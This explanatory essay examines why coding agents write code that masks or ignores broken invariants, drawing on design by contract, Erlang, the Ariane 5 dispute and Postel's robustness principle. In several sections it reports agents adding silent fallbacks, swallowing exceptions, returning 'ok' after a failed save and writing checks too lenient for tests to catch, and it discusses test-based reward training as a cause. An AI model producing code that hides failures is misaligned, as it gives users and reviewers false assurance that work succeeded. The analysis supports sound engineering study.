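# Whether and why coding agents tolerate malformed state instead of enforcing invariants

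## What it means to tolerate or reject malformed state

A coding agent is a language model that takes a programming request in ordinary language, searches a project's files for the relevant places, edits them, runs the tests and tries again when something fails. Earlier tools completed the line that a programmer was typing. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes this shift from the perspective of a company that trains such models. By February 2026, about 28.66% of the repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub had adopted coding agents, according to a study cited in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026).

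A program's state is the data it holds at a given moment while running, such as the contents of a shopping basket or the balance of an account. Programs rely on this data meeting certain conditions, called invariants, whenever other code can see it. For example, the total of an order should always equal the sum of the prices of the items purchased. State that breaks an invariant is malformed. Many programmers report that coding agents respond to malformed state by writing code that keeps running as if nothing were wrong.

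*Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of Python's official tutorial, distinguishes syntax errors, which are mistakes in how someone typed the program, from exceptions, which arise while the program runs. For example, adding a number to a missing value raises an exception. Unless some part of the program catches the exception, the program stops and prints a message that identifies the line where it occurred. Code that catches an exception is called a handler, and it can respond in any way or ignore the exception.

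An automated test is a short piece of code that runs other code and compares the result with the right answer. *How to Write Tests*, from the Rust manual, gives the usual three steps: set up the data, run the code, and assert that the results are as expected. A test for a revenue report might supply two orders worth 100 and 250 and assert that the total is 350.

### One order without a total

Suppose the shop has three orders, worth 100, 250 and 400, but the third order's total is missing from its record. Python represents a missing value as `None`.

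```python
orders = [
    {"id": 1, "lines": [60, 40],   "total": 100},
    {"id": 2, "lines": [250],      "total": 250},
    {"id": 3, "lines": [150, 250], "total": None},
]
```

True revenue is 750. A report that rejects the bad record compares each total with its lines and stops at the first mismatch:

```python
revenue = 0
for order in orders:
    if order["total"] != sum(order["lines"]):
        raise ValueError(f"order {order['id']}: total does not match lines")
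    revenue += order["total"]
```

Nobody gets a revenue figure, but somebody learns that order 3 is damaged. A report that repairs the record restores the invariant by a known rule and leaves a visible trace of the correction:

```python
revenue = 0
for order in orders:
    if order["total"] != sum(order["lines"]):
        order["total"] = sum(order["lines"])
        print(f"order {order['id']}: total rebuilt from lines")
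    revenue += order["total"]
```

This one reports 750. The repair is sound only because the shop defines a total as the sum of the lines. If totals could also include a discount that the lines leave out, the same code might report the wrong total.

Masking hides the violation. Here the addition fails on the third order, a handler catches the exception, and the order counts as 0:

```python
revenue = 0
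for order in orders:
    try:
        revenue += order["total"]
    except TypeError:
        revenue += 0
```

The report now shows 350, less than half the true figure, and it looks exactly like a correct report.

To ignore the problem is to compute on the malformed state with no check at all. Plain Python makes that difficult in this case, because adding `None` to a number raises an exception whether or not the programmer thought about it. Other tools are more permissive. With pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, one line is enough:

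```python
revenue = pandas.DataFrame(orders)["total"].sum()
```

The answer is again 350, because pandas treats missing values as zero when it sums a column, as its *Working with missing data* explains. NumPy, a related library for numerical work, represents a missing value as a special number, NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes NaN also becomes NaN, without raising an error; the notebook *Missing Values* compares it to a virus. A report of "nan" is useless, but a reader will at least see that something is wrong.

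Plain Python offers no such protection if the third total is wrong instead of missing. If it is 40, the addition succeeds, the handler in the masking version never runs, and the report comes to 390. Only the two versions that compare totals with lines detect the error.

Tolerating malformed state means masking it or ignoring it. All four versions of the report pass the test that uses two sound orders, so passing it is no reason to prefer any of them.

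Masking often takes the form of a fallback, which is a second code path or a default value used when the intended path fails. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes asking an agent to group a wiki's pages by topic with an established clustering algorithm. He writes that agents given such a task usually add a simpler path, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, in case the algorithm fails. Someone who then looks at the groups may not be able to tell whether the algorithm ran. Parris (2026) gives a starker example in *AIRA*, a framework for auditing AI-generated code. A function returns the status "ok" when it saves some data, but if saving fails, it logs a warning and still returns "ok". Logging the warning does not repair the failure, because the data is still unsaved and the code that called the function proceeds as if it had been saved.

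### Where the data came from, and what kind of fault it is

The right response depends partly on where the data came from. Khlebnikov and Lakos (2020), in *Defensive Checking Versus Input Validation*, a paper for the C++ standards committee, divide a program's assumptions into those that always hold if the program is correct and those that depend on something outside it. If a customer types letters into a shop's quantity box, the mistake is the customer's, not a bug in the program. Such mistakes will continue at much the same rate however good the program becomes, so checking for them is part of its ordinary job, and asking the customer to try again is a good response. If the shop's own code computes a total and then loses it, the code has a bug that no customer can correct. Shore, in *Fail Fast and User Interaction*, makes a similar distinction for settings files. He advocates failing fast,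 which means rejecting at once, and considers it fine for a program to stop at a missing setting where only developers edit the file.

It can be hard to tell internal state from external state. A row in the shop's database seems internal, but last year's version of the program may have written it. Khlebnikov and Lakos count an assumption as internal only within a region of code where a programmer could prove, at least in principle, that the condition is true on every path to the check. They warn that such a proof no longer holds when old and new versions of cooperating programs run side by side. By their standard, an agent is right to add a check that always runs if the third order came from long-term storage. How that check should handle the missing total is a separate question.

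A network timeout is a different kind of trouble from a lost total. Networks fail now and then, everyone who writes software for them expects it, and a program that waits two seconds and asks again is working as designed. A broken invariant is a bug, and asking again will not bring the total back. Most languages lump bugs and recoverable errors together, as Duffy noted in *The Error Model* (2016), an account of designing a language for an experimental operating system. Python is a case in point, since both kinds of trouble arrive as exceptions and a single handler can catch both:

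```python
try:
    orders = fetch_orders()
    revenue = sum(order["total"] for order in orders)
except Exception:
    revenue = 0
```

Whoever wrote this may have been thinking only of the timeout. But the damaged order raises an exception inside the same block, so the handler catches that too, and the shop's revenue comes out as 0. A handler that caught only timeouts, and covered only the line that fetches the orders, would have exposed the bug.

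Some languages build the separation in. As *Error Handling* explains, Rust has one mechanism for errors a program may recover from and another, the panic, that stops execution. The Rust Book, the language's manual, advises a panic when code could end up in a "bad state", meaning a broken assumption, guarantee, contract or invariant, such as a missing value. The chapter *To panic or not to panic* says at least one further condition must also apply. Two of these conditions are that nobody expects the bad state to occur occasionally and that later code relies on its absence, and the lost total meets both.

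Khlebnikov and Lakos call recovering from a defect and continuing normally "a dubious engineering practice". Programmers do not foresee their own bugs, so they can hardly write recovery code that reliably finds a bug's source or the extent of the damage. Recovery code also runs only when the program is already defective, which makes it hard to test and likely to contain bugs of its own.

Rejection also has drawbacks. Coding Horror's *What's Worse Than Crashing?* grants that failing fast is reasonable advice for developers, but objects that users see a crash as one more meaningless message between them and their work. *Robust Software Isn't About Error Handling* discusses an outage that began with a failed assertion (an assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false). It recommends limiting how much one failure can bring down, for example by trying a new version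 on a small part of the system first. The shop can limit the damage on a smaller scale by refusing only order 3 and printing "350 from two orders, one order excluded as damaged". Khlebnikov and Lakos themselves make an exception for new checks added to software that has worked for years. If such a check fails, they see practical reasons to report the failure and continue.

A program should survive some violations. The complaint about coding agents concerns the others, in which the program's own state breaks an invariant and nothing reports it.

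### Many checks, few rejections

It is tempting to measure how careful a program is by counting its checks. The following function has three.

```python
def order_total(order):
    if not order:
        return 0
    if order.get("total") is None:
        return 0
    try:
        return float(order["total"])
    except (TypeError, ValueError):
        return 0
```

All three result in 0, and none rejects anything. If they were deleted and the report added up `order["total"]` directly, the program would be stricter, because a Python exception would stop it at the third order. Agent-written code can therefore have too many error handlers and too few rejections at the same time.

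Programming teachers knew this pattern long before language models. In *Specification of methods*, Norvell (2009) shows students a function that searches a list for a number and returns its position. The function's contract, its agreement with callers, requires them to supply a list. One imaginary student checks for a missing list and returns 0, which callers will interpret as meaning the number was found in the first position. Norvell calls this poor programming because, once the student has bothered to check, "it is better to make someone aware of the failures".

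Scattering checks can also make malformed state harder to reject. In *Parse, don't validate*, skalt relays a warning about "shotgun parsing", which means spreading validity checks throughout a program instead of validating data when it enters. By the time a later check finds an error, the program may already have acted on the bad data, for example by sending an invoice. In *Good Software Doesn’t Double Check*, Boris the Brave similarly criticizes agents for repeatedly checking an assumption without ensuring that it holds across the program. As the code changes, he writes, the separate checks become inconsistent.

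A program that calls a language model can have checks that are inadequate. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source programs where the program calls a language model and acts on the reply. Because a missing check leaves no trace in the code, one AI agent worked out which conditions each call required without seeing how the program enforced them. Another extracted the conditions the code did enforce, and human reviewers went over the results. The programs had checks both before and after the call in 82% of the places, but only 5.3% of the places met every required condition. In one program, STORM, a model judges whether a user's topic is acceptable and should answer "Yes." or "No." The code looks only for a reply that starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" lets the topic through. Coding agents did not necessarily write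 these programs, so the figures show that counting checks is generally a poor way to measure enforcement, not that agents habitually write inadequate checks.

*Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) gives an example from model-written code. In a Java library, a video post may carry an embed code or a video file, but not both. The original code rejects the file if any embed code is present, even an empty string, whereas the model-generated version accepts the file if the string is empty. The test supplied with the task used "something" as the embed code. Both versions reject the file in that case, so the test could not distinguish them. Among the errors of this type in the study, excess leniency was the most common.

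Separate studies of language models support the two halves of the complaint. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists overbroad exception handling and redundant checks for missing values among the patterns that models amplify. *ContractEval* (2025) notes that the usual benchmarks supply only well-formed inputs, so they never measure whether code rejects malformed ones. In its own tests, which did measure this, the five open-source models given ordinary instructions solved 75 to 82% of the tasks at the first attempt but enforced none of the contracts.

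Raw counts from real projects are harder to interpret. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) studied sets of changes that five coding agents had submitted to software projects. In the Python changes whose test coverage could be measured, the agents had added 1,356 lines of exception-handling code and 536 lines that raise an exception. In Java, they had added 43 handling lines and 80 raising lines. There is no human baseline, and a handler that retries after a timeout counts the same as one that turns a lost total into 0. Over 80% of the Python lines of either kind were never run by any test, so the projects' tests mostly don't show what those handlers do with a damaged record.

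### Training, and two separate questions

Developers train coding models in stages. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing and code, and so picks up the good and bad habits of the programmers who wrote it. Developers then train it to imitate chosen demonstrations and adjust it again using people's judgements of which answers they prefer. The next stage is reinforcement learning on tests. The model's code earns a reward when it passes automated tests, and training makes whatever the model did to earn the reward more likely. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) treats imitation and reinforcement learning as the two complementary ways to train an agent, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), named learning from automatically checkable rewards as the major new stage of 2025. In *Rufus-Air*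 (2026), the model gets 1 if all the tests pass at the end of its work and 0 otherwise, with no separate score for quality. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, reward the fraction of hidden checks that the new code passes, and on changes to existing projects they cut the reward to zero if the agent breaks any test of behaviour that worked before.

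People who describe the tendency usually also offer an explanation for it. Karpathy (2025) wrote on social media that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions" and blamed whatever AI companies do to them during reinforcement learning. Goedecke's best guess is that reinforcement learning also explains fallbacks, and Boris the Brave gives the same explanation for redundant checks. Parris suspects the cause is human raters, to whom a crash looks worse than a wrong answer. Because these writers describe much the same behavior but disagree about its cause, it makes sense to consider separately whether agents tolerate malformed state and why.

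Determining whether coding agents tend to tolerate malformed state instead of enforcing invariants requires comparing their behaviour either with that of people doing similar work or with what the task clearly required. Bad examples alone are not enough, because human programmers also mask errors and some violations should be tolerated.

To test whether training causes agents to mask errors, it is useful to compare versions of one model that differ only in their training. Evidence that agents mask errors wouldn't settle the cause, because a model could have learned to do so from the human code it first imitated, before any test rewarded it. Even if test rewards do favour masking, the agents people use today might not do it, since a later stage of training or an instruction from the user could have undone the effect.

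## What design by contract says about who should check

The shop's revenue report can check each order's total against its lines, or it can rely on the code that created the orders to have checked. If both check, two copies of the same rule have to be kept consistent, but if neither does, order 3 goes undetected. Bertrand Meyer, the computer scientist who designed the programming language Eiffel, developed a theory about this choice called design by contract. His chapter *Design by Contract* (1991) explains it at length, and his article *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) is a shorter account.

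### Duties on both sides

Meyer starts with the example of a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. A customer who brings a 9 kg parcel has no claim on the courier.

A routine (a function or method) has the same relationship with the code that calls it. Its precondition is what the caller must make true before the call, and its postcondition is what the routine must make true by the time it returns. For a routine that adds an element to a table of limited size, the precondition is that the table has room. The postcondition is that a search for the element's key finds the element and that the table holds one more element than before.

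Meyer borrows a notation from the theory of program proofs. {P} A {Q} means that if the instructions A start in a state where P is true, Q will be true when they finish. For the line that adds up the shop's revenue, one could write:

{total is a number} `revenue += total` {revenue has grown by total}

The formula applies only when P is true at the start. Order 3 has no total, so the routine could crash, return zero or return a plausible wrong number without violating the formula. A strong precondition therefore makes the routine easier to write. Meyer jokes that the most comfortable job in the world is implementing a routine whose precondition is "false", since no call to it will ever be correct.

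A programmer can also use the division of duties to locate a bug. The caller is at fault if the precondition was false at the call, and the routine is at fault if the precondition was true but the postcondition still failed. When the report crashes on order 3, Python's error message points to the line that adds, but under this contract the bug is in the code that supplied an order without a total. Making the adding line accept a missing total stops the crash without fixing that code.

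### An invariant holds between calls

A precondition belongs to one routine. An invariant belongs to a whole class, which is a kind of data together with the routines that work on it. Here is the shop's order as a class:

```python
class Order:
    def __init__(self, id, lines, total):
        if total != sum(lines):
            raise ValueError(f"order {id}: total does not match lines")
        self.id = id
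        self.lines = list(lines)
        self.total = total

    def add_line(self, price):
        self.lines.append(price)
        self.total += price
```

The routine called `__init__` is the constructor, which runs once, when the program creates an order. Writing INV for the invariant, Meyer calls a class correct if its routines satisfy two formulas:

- every constructor: {precondition} body {postcondition and INV}
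- every public routine: {precondition and INV} body {postcondition and INV}

The constructor has to establish the invariant and cannot assume it, because there is no order yet. A public routine may assume the invariant and has to preserve it. Meyer, Arkadova and Kogtenkov (2021), in *The concept of class invariant in object-oriented programming*, compare this to mathematical induction. Anyone who has proved that a property holds for 0, and that it holds for the next number whenever it holds for one, can rely on it for 386 without checking 385. Similarly, a programmer who has checked the constructor and `add_line` once can rely on the total everywhere else. Invariants would be largely useless if every caller had to establish them before every call, a burden Meyer, Arkadova and Kogtenkov call the "Scandalous Obligation".

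The invariant may be temporarily false while a routine runs. Suppose a customer adds an item for 90 to order 2. The program has to change one of two stored values first, so after the first line of `add_line`, the order's lines sum to 340 but the total is still 250. The second line restores the invariant. Meyer (2016), in *Class invariants*, likens this to a shared office kitchen, where anyone may make a mess while cooking as long as they clean up for the next person. A check between the two lines of `add_line` would report a fault in a correct program.

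The induction fails if a routine calls other code that calls back into the same object before the routine has restored the invariant. Meyer and colleagues trace the 2016 theft of $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, to this sort of callback. Python programmers are more likely to encounter a different gap. Any code that holds an order can write `order.lines.append(90)`, which changes the lines without updating the total. The order is then malformed even though every routine of the class is correct. Storing the lines as a tuple, a Python sequence that code cannot modify in place, closes most of that gap.

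### The case against defensive programming

Meyer argued that redundant checks do harm because each one adds code, which creates more places for something to go wrong, and those places seem to call for further checks. He was objecting to defensive programming, which textbooks of the time recommended. It meant putting as many checks as possible into every routine, including checks that its callers had already made, on the grounds that extra checks might not help but could do no harm.

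Meyer's rule is that a condition belongs either in a routine's precondition or in an `if` inside its body, never both. For `order_total`, the function with three checks that all return 0, either the contract accepts orders without a total and states what the function returns for them, or it requires a total and the body returns it. Benchmarks such as ContractEval mark a function down for failing to reject malformed input, which assumes that the function is responsible for checking. Under Meyer's rule, that depends on the contract.

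Bertrand Meyer has no fixed view on whether the caller or the routine should do the checking. He calls a routine "demanding" if its precondition is strong and "tolerant" if it is weak, and he would choose whichever makes the whole program simpler. A tolerant routine in his sense includes unusual input in its contract, so accepting that input is not a violation. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* gives an invariant for a tank in a chemical plant under which "full" means within 3% of capacity. The invariant shows readers how much deviation the program allows, while callers get no such notice from a `return 0` in an exception handler.

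Eiffel's own libraries are demanding. Asking for the first element of an empty list is the caller's mistake. Meyer explains that this doesn't require every caller to repeat the same test, because a caller must guarantee the precondition but need not test it. Code that has just put an element into a list can take one out without checking whether the list is empty. If many callers do need the test and would all react in the same way, the precondition was too strict and the reaction should move into the routine. If they would react differently, only the callers can decide what to do. Depending on the caller, a missing total might need to stop a report, delay an invoice or send someone to look through the records, so `order_total` is a poor place to settle on 0.

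Sometimes a caller cannot sensibly test in advance whether an operation will work. Finding out whether a set of linear equations has a solution takes about as much work as solving it. A file that exists when the program checks may be gone when the program reads it. Meyer has the caller attempt the operation in these cases and then check whether it worked. He recommends ordinary `if` statements for mistakes users make when typing.

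When a routine's body omits the check, Eiffel can still test the conditions itself and raise an exception if one is false. In the early 1990s it tested preconditions by default. According to *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (2026), Eiffel asserts preconditions just before each call during development and testing, and removes the checks from the finished program. A bug that survives testing can then produce malformed state that the finished program does not detect. Meyer accepts that an unmonitored routine may behave arbitrarily when its precondition is false. He would rather put the effort into preventing such bugs, which is reasonable, but it is risky to count on having none.

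Python has no built-in preconditions, so a programmer who wants one checked at run time writes an `if` and a `raise` at the top of the function. This looks like defensive programming but serves the same purpose as Eiffel's monitored preconditions, and Meyer concedes that without assertions defensive programming "may be the only reasonable approach". He objects to the complexity that every redundant check adds, whether it raises an exception or returns a default. He separately, and more harshly, criticizes code that finds a violation and hides it.

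### Retry, or report failure

While preparing the 1991 chapter, Meyer looked for advice on handling exceptions. He read work on the research language CLU and textbooks on Ada, a language commissioned by the US Department of Defense, and found many examples that raised exceptions but few that handled them. One book's square-root function, given a negative number, printed an error message and returned to its caller as though the call had succeeded. Meyer imagined the function in a missile control system, where the general might not see the message until after the missile had hit him.

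He proposed three laws. A call either fulfils the routine's contract or fails to. A failure must cause an exception in the caller. A routine that meets an exception must restore its objects to a consistent state and then either try again or report failure to its own caller. He later added a rare third response for false alarms from the operating system, such as a signal that the user has resized a window. In an example from Eiffel Software, a routine tries up to 100 times to send a message over an unreliable line, then passes the exception on if every attempt fails.

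The second attempt may use a different strategy, so the laws permit fallbacks that meet the original postcondition. If the shop's main server is down and a backup server holds the same orders, reading from the backup fulfils the contract. The fallback in Goedecke's wiki example does not fulfil its contract, because a routine whose job is to group by topic has failed if it returns an alphabetical list.

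Restoring the invariant is the part that programmers most easily forget. Suppose a web form delivers a price as text and the program calls `order.add_line("90")`. The first statement in the routine appends the text to the order's lines. The second raises an exception, because Python cannot add text to a number. If a handler further up catches the exception and the program continues, the order's lines are 250 and "90" but its total is 250. Swapping the two statements in `add_line` avoids this, because the addition then fails before anything has changed.

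Meyer compares the normal body of a routine to a cook and its exception handler to a firefighter. The cook may assume that the restaurant is not on fire and has to produce meals. The firefighter can assume nothing and only has to put the fire out. A handler that returns 0 as the shop's revenue is producing a result, which is the normal body's job.

### Thirty-two cases or one

When checks are scattered across functions, the number of cases to handle grows quickly. Suppose an order has five fields (customer, address, date, lines and total) and any of them may be missing. There are then 2^5 = 32 kinds of record, only one of which is complete. A function that uses all five fields needs a correct response to each kind, so ten such functions need 320 responses. If a constructor rejects incomplete records, each function has only one case to handle, and the whole program needs five checks, all in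 one place. If each field could also hold a value of the wrong type, there would be 3^5 = 243 kinds of record.

These are upper limits. A function that reads only the lines and the total has four cases, and a single `if` can treat all 31 incomplete records alike. But then every function must use the same treatment. If one report skips orders without an address and another counts them, the two will disagree and neither will show an error. Boris the Brave warns of this inconsistency. His example is an agent that tests three conditions to read one height from a settings file, and his remedy is to establish each fact once.

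A constructor also shouldn't require every field. Customers who collect their orders in person have no reason to give an address, and a shop that rejects them loses sales. Two optional fields can each be present or absent, which gives four valid cases that the functions using those fields have to handle.

Thirty years after the courier example, Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, applied a related calculation, which goes back to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, to programs written by AI. If each part of a program independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, a program of 1,000 parts is entirely correct with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With 5,000 parts, the probability is below 1%. Meyer concludes that output which is only probably correct must be combined with contracts and machine-checked proofs, and he suggests that AI could draft the contracts too. Independence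 is a strong assumption, and a program with one faulty part may still be useful. Meyer exempts demos and casual scripts.

Models do seem able to draft contracts. In *Automated Generation of Code Contracts*, Greiner, Bühlmann and colleagues trained two small models to write preconditions and postconditions for existing Java code, and over 95% of the results compiled. However, a contract inferred from code alone can specify the code's bugs as correct behavior.

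### Letting types carry the check

A constructor rejects a bad record while the program runs. A type checker can find some mistakes earlier, by reading the code. A type is a description of the values a variable may hold, such as "number" or "order", and the checker looks for places where the code supplies the wrong kind. Alexis King's essay *Parse, don't validate* (2019), whose title skalt's notes share, explains how to make types remember that a check has taken place. Compare two functions:

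```python
def check_order(record: dict) -> None: ...
def parse_order(record: dict) -> Order: ...
```

Both `check_order` and `parse_order` raise an exception if the record is bad. After `check_order`, the program still holds the same raw record (a `dict`), and its type doesn't show that it passed, so whoever writes the next function may well check again. `parse_order` returns an `Order`, which the program can only obtain if the constructor accepted the data. A function that takes an `Order` needs no check of its own, and the type checker flags any call that passes a raw record. In King's example, if a function only confirms that a list has elements, later code must still handle the empty case, while a function that returns a "non-empty list" guarantees a first element. Eiffel handles the same problem with a precondition.

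Programmers in this tradition also try to "make illegal states unrepresentable", in Yaron Minsky's phrase, by choosing types that cannot express a malformed value. The shop could delete the `total` field and add up the lines whenever someone needs the total. No stored total could then disagree with the lines, but the program would have to repeat the calculation. Meyer describes the same tradeoff with bank accounts. One version computes the balance from the deposits and withdrawals each time. Another stores the balance for speed, and only that version needs an invariant to keep the figures consistent.

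Everyday type systems cannot express every invariant. Meyer mentions a network that must contain no loops, which requires a function that searches for them. A rule that every order belongs to an existing customer depends on the whole database. Python also ignores type annotations at run time, so data from outside still has to go through a function like `parse_order`. Within those limits, types reduce the temptation to re-check, and Boris the Brave uses strict types for that purpose when he works with agents.

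### Programs that carry on

Martin Rinard and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (2004). A buggy C program can read or write past the end of a block of memory, which may crash the program or let an attacker take it over. Rinard's team changed a compiler so that the programs it produced checked each memory access. When an access was invalid, the program discarded the write or made up a value for the read, then continued. The made-up values cycled through the small integers so that a loop searching for a particular character would eventually find it and end.

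They tried this on five widely used programs with known memory errors, including the web server Apache and the email reader Pine. A version of Pine that stopped at the first invalid access was safe from attack, but it stopped at every startup if the inbox contained a message with a certain kind of sender field. The failure-oblivious version cut the field short in the list of messages and let the user read their mail.

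This is masking, done systematically by a compiler. Rinard and colleagues explain that it worked because a server handles many largely separate requests, so an error in one seldom affects the next. Sometimes the shortened data then failed an ordinary validity check, and the program rejected the request. The revenue report has neither advantage, because every order feeds into a single number and no later step checks it. Their result supports masking in the limited class of programs where errors stay local and a stopped service is worse than a flawed answer.

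Erlang, a language that the telecoms company Ericsson developed for its switching equipment, is famous for keeping systems running through errors, but it tolerates crashes, not bad data. Joe Armstrong, one of its creators, described the approach in his doctoral thesis, *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (2003), and, like Meyer, advised against defensive programming. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory. A process that cannot do its job crashes, and another process, its supervisor, starts a fresh copy in a known good state. The malformed state disappears with the crashed process. One phone call may drop while the rest continue. Restarting does not help when the damaged order sits in a database, because the new process reads it and crashes too. After too many restarts in a short time, the supervisor therefore stops restarting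 processes and passes the failure to its own supervisor.

### The dispute over Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 40 seconds after take-off, at a reported cost of half a billion dollars. *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) traces the loss to software in the rocket's inertial reference system, a navigation unit. The software tried to store a number in 16 bits, but the number was too large to fit. Nothing caught the resulting exception, and it brought down the on-board computers.

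The engineers had foreseen this type of error and examined each such conversion. They protected only four of the seven variables, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They had written the code for Ariane 4 ten years earlier, and their reasoning was sound for that rocket, but Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory.

Jézéquel and Meyer blame the crash on reusing code without a contract. The limit on `horizontal_bias` appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. They propose the precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias` and think it would "probably" have prevented the crash, mainly because reviewers would have checked every call against it.

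Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, examined each step in that chain. The developers considered the overflow improbable, so they might never have written the precondition. The proposed precondition is faulty because it tests an integer, although the failure came earlier, when a floating-point number was converted to an integer, and because it sets no lower limit. The specification given to the company that built the unit deliberately left out Ariane 5's flight path, so reviewers there could not have known that the condition would be false. A realistic test of the whole system would have exposed the problem without any contracts. Meyer (2000), in *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*, replied that the article never claimed that using Eiffel alone would have avoided the bug, and that its point was about the culture that goes with contracts.

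Garlington's argument is more convincing for this particular rocket. A precondition helps only if someone compares it with the actual data, and the people who would have done that did not have the data. This doesn't refute the more modest claim that an assumption should be written where the next user of the code will see it.

Ariane is also a poor example for arguing that programs should stop at every violation. The failed calculation aligned the unit before launch and had no use once the rocket was in the air. A handler that discarded the result and carried on would probably have saved the flight. But this would have been safe only because nothing depended on the result, and a programmer who knew that could have switched the calculation off at take-off.

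### Contracts and assertions in human code

Most human programmers do not write formal contracts, so an agent that omits them is following common practice. Greiner and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that most object-oriented software has no contracts, that programs in languages such as Eiffel have more but usually incomplete ones, and that there is no evidence of growing adoption. They cite explanations including the effort of writing contracts, poor tools and a lack of training. When they searched public code for Java routines annotated in JML, a notation for contracts, they found 73 projects with about 14,000 such routines. The search covered only that notation, so it missed equivalent checks written as an `if` that raises an exception.

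Projects that adopt contracts tend to keep using them. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler et al., 2014), co-written by Meyer, followed 21 projects in Eiffel, C# and Java through more than 7,700 revisions. In most of the projects, over a third of the program elements had contracts, and that share stayed fairly stable. The projects were selected because they used contracts, so the figure doesn't show how common contracts are in general. *Contracts in the Wild* (Dietrich et al., 2017) examined 200 popular Java projects and found less use than expected, with large differences between projects.

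It is harder to establish whether any of this reduces bugs. *Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (Casalnuovo et al., 2015) found that functions with assertions in C and C++ projects had fewer defects. *Revisiting Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (Kochhar and Lo, 2017) partly repeated the work on 185 Java projects, containing about a million methods, and also found a statistically significant but small relationship between assertions and defects. It also found that developers who added assertions to a method usually had more experience with it than those who didn't, and people who know a piece of code well probably make fewer mistakes in it anyway. Eiffel Software describes a "dramatic drop in the number of bugs" among those who adopt its methods, but the evidence it offers is the author's experience. Neither study of assertions found an effect that large.

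## What tolerance did to internet protocols

Meyer could assign checking to either the caller or the routine because the same people can usually change both. The engineers who built the early internet rarely had that choice, because they had to connect computers running software from many universities and companies. The programmers at these places often shared only a protocol, a written specification of the messages that two programs exchange. Specifications are often ambiguous, so two programmers can both follow the same one faithfully and still write programs that cannot communicate.

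Jon Postel, who edited many of the early specifications, wrote in *Transmission Control Protocol* (1981) that programs should follow the rule "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". Engineers call this the robustness principle, or Postel's law. A sender should follow the narrowest reading of the specification and a receiver should allow for the widest, so that messages get through even when the two programmers understood the text differently. In a 1980 version, quoted in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012), Postel asked receivers to "not object to technical errors where the meaning is still clear".

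*RFC 1122* (1989), a list of requirements for computers on the internet, extended the rule to every layer of the network's software. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish standards and advice.) If a specification lists four error codes, for example, a program that receives a fifth may log it but must not fail. *RFC 1122* also told programmers to assume that the network is full of "malevolent entities" and to record strange events. It urged vendors to ship default settings that follow the standard, even if other settings would work better with faulty systems.

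Many programmers nevertheless took Postel to mean they should accept almost anything. According to Levine (2024), on a Unix history mailing list, people who knew Postel say he meant receivers to be liberal where a specification is ambiguous, not where a message is plainly wrong. The 1980 wording is slightly broader because it also covers errors, but it still requires the message's meaning to be clear.

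### How a fault becomes part of the protocol

*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), an RFC from the committee that oversees the internet's architecture, describes how tolerance affects protocols over the years. Suppose a standard for exchanging orders requires dates in the form 2026-03-04, but one popular shop program writes 2026-3-4.

1. Receivers accept the short date because its meaning is clear. Nobody complains to the shop program's developers, so they never fix it.
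2. Other programmers try short dates, find that every receiver accepts them, and start sending them too.
3. A new company writes a receiver that follows the standard exactly and rejects short dates. Its customers cannot receive orders that every rival product handles, so the company has to accept short dates as well.

By this point the standard no longer describes what programs must do. Anyone writing a new implementation has to discover the accepted faults by experiment and copy them, which engineers call "bug-for-bug compatibility".

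Thomson and Schinazi observe that widely used protocols seem to settle into one of two stable states. If most receivers are strict, a faulty new sender fails immediately and its developers fix it. New receivers have a reason to be tolerant when most existing ones already are. A tolerant protocol is then hard to tighten, because the first strict receiver loses customers without changing anyone else's behaviour. This is a judgement from experience, since a controlled experiment on the whole internet isn't possible, but the incentives are easy to follow.

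One of their examples shows that a fault can also become entrenched on the receiving side. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a browser opens a connection with a message that may end in a list of optional extensions. Some widely used servers were too strict and closed the connection if the last extension was empty, even though the protocol allows this. Developers of browsers and other clients had to work around the fault by putting a non-empty extension last, instead of getting the servers fixed.

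Thomson and Schinazi propose active maintenance as the remedy. When a programmer finds a message that the specification calls faulty but doesn't say how to handle, they report the gap. The protocol's maintainers then agree on a rule, amend the specification and update their programs. If the fault is an ordinary bug in someone else's program, the best response may be to contact the developer, because one fix takes less work in the long run than a workaround in every other program.

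They pair this with what they call "virtuous intolerance", which means producing a fatal error for conditions the specification does not cover, so that somebody notices. It works only if enough receivers are strict that a new sender soon connects to one, and if the error reaches someone who can fix the fault. Newer protocols such as QUIC therefore send an explanatory message back to the faulty program.

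Strict rules can still be bad rules, as in BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other which routes they offer. The original standard required a router that received a malformed message to reset the whole session with the neighbour that sent it. But a router may copy part of a route's description from a neighbour without checking it, so the sender may not be the one that made the mistake. Many operators ignored the rule and treated only the affected route as withdrawn. A later RFC adopted their practice and gave precise rules for each kind of error. Withdrawing only the affected route is much like leaving order 3 out of the revenue report, noting the omission, and adding up the rest.

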